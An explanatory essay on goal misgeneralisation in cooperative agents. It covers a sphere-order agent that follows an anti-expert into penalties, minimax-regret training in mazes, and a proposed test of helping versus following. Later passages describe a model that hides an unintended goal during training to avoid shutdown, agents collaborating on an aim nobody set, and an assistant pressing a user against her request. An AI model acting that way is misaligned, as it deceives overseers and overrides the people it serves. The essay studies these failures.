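The same problem can arise in a much simpler setting, such as a game set in a kitchen that makes tomato, onion and mushroom soup. In every training game, only one soup earns points, and the cook wants to make that soup and picks up the right ingredients. An agent trained there could learn to help the cook, to copy the cook, or to earn points by using the cook as a guide. In every game, all three goals lead it to add the same ingredient, so the reward can't favour one goal over another, although one may be easier for the network to learn.

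In the lever game, a slip of the partner's hand is enough to distinguish an agent that helps its partner from one that copies it. A test that separates all three goals needs a cook who wants one thing and does another, while a third thing earns points. Suppose the cook has been making mushroom soup for a friend, always taking mushrooms from the box by the door. While the cook is out, someone swaps that box with a box of onions as the agent watches. The cook comes back and picks up an onion without looking. A sign in the kitchen shows that only tomato soup now earns points.

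| Agent's goal | Ingredient added in training, when mushroom soup earns points | Ingredient added in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Help the cook | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| Follow the cook | Mushroom | Onion |
| Earn points | Mushroom | Tomato |

The agent has to see both the swap and the sign. Otherwise, it might choose the wrong ingredient out of ignorance, whatever its goal.

### Following an expert into penalties

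Shah and colleagues report an experiment that separates two of these goals. The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues. They wanted it to learn from another player's demonstration during a game, as people learn from one another.

The game takes place in a 3D world with obstacles and several coloured spheres, which the agent must visit in a hidden order. With n spheres there are (n − 1)! possible circular orders, and two of them earn reward, one being the reverse of the other. A random guess is therefore right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The rewards are:

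- +1 for the first sphere the agent enters, and for each correct next sphere.
- −1 for a wrong sphere, after which the agent continues as if that sphere had been its first.
- 0 for going back into the sphere it has just left.

The agent sees nearby objects and the colours of the spheres through a simulated laser scanner. It also observes the reward it has just received, but not the correct order. In training, a scripted expert that knew the order often accompanied the agent, disappearing and reappearing during the game so that the agent had to remember the route. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, not for following the expert.

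The designers did encourage it to watch the expert, however. They added the task of predicting where the expert was, and agents trained without this task failed to learn the game. They also measured how much the agent relied on the demonstration:

½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present only for the first half. The metric is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and about 1 for one that follows perfectly and then remembers the route.

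In a small, flat world, this measure rose to 0.75 and then to nearly 1 before falling back towards 0. By then, the agent had learned to find the order by trial and error, and its game score was higher than ever. Bhoopchand and colleagues prevented this last stage in their main agent by making the world harder whenever the measure rose too high. They wanted an agent that learned from others, so they kept it in situations where it needed the expert, which probably strengthened its habit of following.

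Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far less than an agent acting at random, although it could observe every penalty and could have stopped following to look for the right order itself.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They contrast it with an ordinary failure, in which the agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. The agent with the anti-expert still navigated well, so its result was worse than if it had done nothing, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

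Two episodes recorded by Bhoopchand and colleagues make the behaviour look even more persistent. In one, a bot demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent kept repeating the route alone. In the other, the bot switched from the correct route to a wrong one halfway through the episode, and the agent followed it into the wrong spheres. The agent had already completed the correct route and could usually remember such a route after the expert disappeared, so it probably followed the bot despite remembering the correct route.

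The agent coped much better with experts that moved badly than with experts that went to the wrong place, which it had not learned to handle. It could still succeed by following an expert when half of the expert's movement was random noise, although it had never trained with a noisy expert.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent did not pursue points in the way its designers intended. It does not distinguish following the partner from helping it, because the anti-expert showed no goal other than taking its own route. The agent may also have pursued points while treating its partner as infallible, since its partners in training had always been right, and its behaviour would have looked the same.

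It is also unclear how often such failures occur. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so those examples aren't evidence of how likely it is. This example is more informative because it turned up in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose.

### How many wrong partners would be enough?

Training with some unreliable partners seems the obvious remedy. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that it learns whom to follow and when to explore alone, but they did not test this.

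A rough calculation shows why the proportion matters. Suppose following earns 1 point per sphere with an expert and −1 with an anti-expert, while exploring alone earns 0.5 on average. If a share w of the partners are anti-experts, the average points per sphere are:

- always following: 1 − 2w
- always exploring: 0.5
- following until the first penalty and then exploring: 1 − 0.5w, ignoring the penalty itself.

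The last strategy is best for any small share w of anti-experts, but it beats always following by only 1.5w points per sphere. At w = 1%, this is 0.015 points, so an agent could easily fail to learn it. Above w = 25%, always exploring beats always following, so an agent might learn to ignore its partners before it learns to choose between them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in mazes without partners. In one game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse can learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and these goals lead to different behavior only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

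Let α be the share of such mazes in training, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these mazes, so it loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average score, it can't rule out this mouse when α is no larger than ε.

The experiments fitted this pattern. With randomly drawn mazes, agents in two of the three games kept pursuing the wrong goal until the goals required different behavior in about 10% of the mazes. In the third game, 1% was enough.

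Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had an adversary choose mazes where the agent had high regret, meaning it scored far below the best possible score for that maze. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods they tested worked when only 1% of the original mazes distinguished the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. When it estimated that score from past games instead, it did worse than random selection in the most complicated game.

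The idea could carry over to partners, but designers would need the right definition of regret. GOAT, which searches for difficult Overcooked partners, defines regret as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus the agent's score with that partner. Suppose two anti-experts score −10 together, an agent that follows one also scores −10, and an agent that explores could score 8. GOAT's regret is −10 − (−10) = 0, so its adversary would not be rewarded for choosing the anti-expert. The regret used in the mazes is 8 − (−10) = 18, which would make the anti-expert a priority. GOAT's measure filters out useless partners, but it would also filter out some that reveal a wrong goal.

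These methods also assume that designers can create situations that reveal which goal the agent is pursuing, and can reward the right behaviour in them. In the mazes, the true goal was simply to reach the cheese, but with a human partner, the designers would have to know what that person wanted before they could reward the agent for helping.

### What more varied partners can separate

More variety does help when it includes the missing situations. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step games also encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step games, the length used in the test.

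Different partners separate different goals, however. In the game with the spheres, the three candidate goals would lead to these actions:

| Partner | Agent that helps | Agent that follows | Agent that seeks points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants points but has the order wrong | Shows the right order | Repeats the mistake | Takes the right order |
| Wants to visit only the blue sphere | Leads or joins it there | Goes to the blue sphere | Takes the right order |
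| Wants the agent to lose points | Loses points | Loses points | Takes the right order |

Training needs both mistaken partners and partners with their own aims to distinguish the three goals. When its partner is mistaken, an agent whose goal is to follow acts differently from an agent with either of the other goals. When its partner has its own aim, the agent that acts differently is the one whose goal is to earn points.

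The goal that training favours depends on the reward. If the agent earns points only for visiting spheres in the right order, then in every row of the table training favours the agent that seeks points. Adding more partners would teach the agent when to trust them, but not to care about the partner that likes blue. Rewarding the agent for achieving its partner's goal would favour helping, even helping the partner in the last row.

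Strouse and colleagues acknowledge both problems with Fictitious Co-Play. They write that it has "no guarantees" of producing an agent that matches its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare. They add that a partner may want to harm others, in which case an agent that served the partner's goals well would do harm. They suggest using human preference data to adjust and filter agents before deployment as a possible safeguard, but leave open whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

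Cooperation among agents can also cause harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which agents worked together on an aim nobody had set for them, although this was not a test of training with varied partners.

Even a population with mistaken and malicious partners leaves out some variation because, as Shah and colleagues point out, training always has features that never change, and nobody can list them all in advance. They imagine an assistant that learns to book Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always chooses restaurants, so the assistant may learn to book restaurants instead of whatever she prefers. When the pandemic starts and she asks for a video call, it tries to talk her into going out. Training with more customers like Alice would not have prevented this, because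 their bookings would also have come from before the pandemic.

In simulated training, one such feature is that every partner is a program. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent still followed recorded human players. This is encouraging for learning from people, but it also means the agent might follow a person who was wrong.

### Testing the three goals separately

A direct test could use the game with the spheres and give each partner a visible goal of its own, such as a colour it likes. Researchers would train several groups of agents for the same number of steps:

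1. With reliable experts only.
2. With experts and partners that are sometimes mistaken.
3. With those partners and others that have different or harmful aims, while still rewarding the agent only for its own points.
4. With the same partners as the third group, but rewarding the agent when its partner achieves a harmless goal and penalising it for helping with a harmful one.

The experiment would vary the share of unreliable partners from well below 1% to above 25% and train several agents at each level. It would then test the agents with kinds of partner that none of them had met in training, such as one that has the order right except for one colour. In each test, the sphere that fits the partner's goal, the sphere the partner would visit next and the sphere that would score highest would all be different, and the agent would have enough information to identify each.

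If the second group stopped following mistaken partners of a new kind, modest variety would be enough to prevent blind following. If the third group used its partners' knowledge but ignored their goals, that would support the argument that variety under a fixed reward only makes agents better at seeking points. The fourth group is the only one rewarded for helping, so its behaviour with new goals would be the real test of goal alignment. To train it, the designers would also have to decide which goals were harmful.

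Behaviour alone would still not show which goal a very capable agent pursues. Shah and colleagues describe a model that has a goal other than the intended one but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. In training, it would act exactly like the intended model, whatever partners it met. They suggest also examining what the model computes, to check that it behaves well for the right reasons.

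Bhoopchand and colleagues found neurons in their agent that indicated whether the expert was present, and another that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere, correct or not. Researchers could extend this work by looking in the retrained agents for activity that depends on whether the partner is right or on its goal, and then altering that activity to see whether the agent behaves differently.
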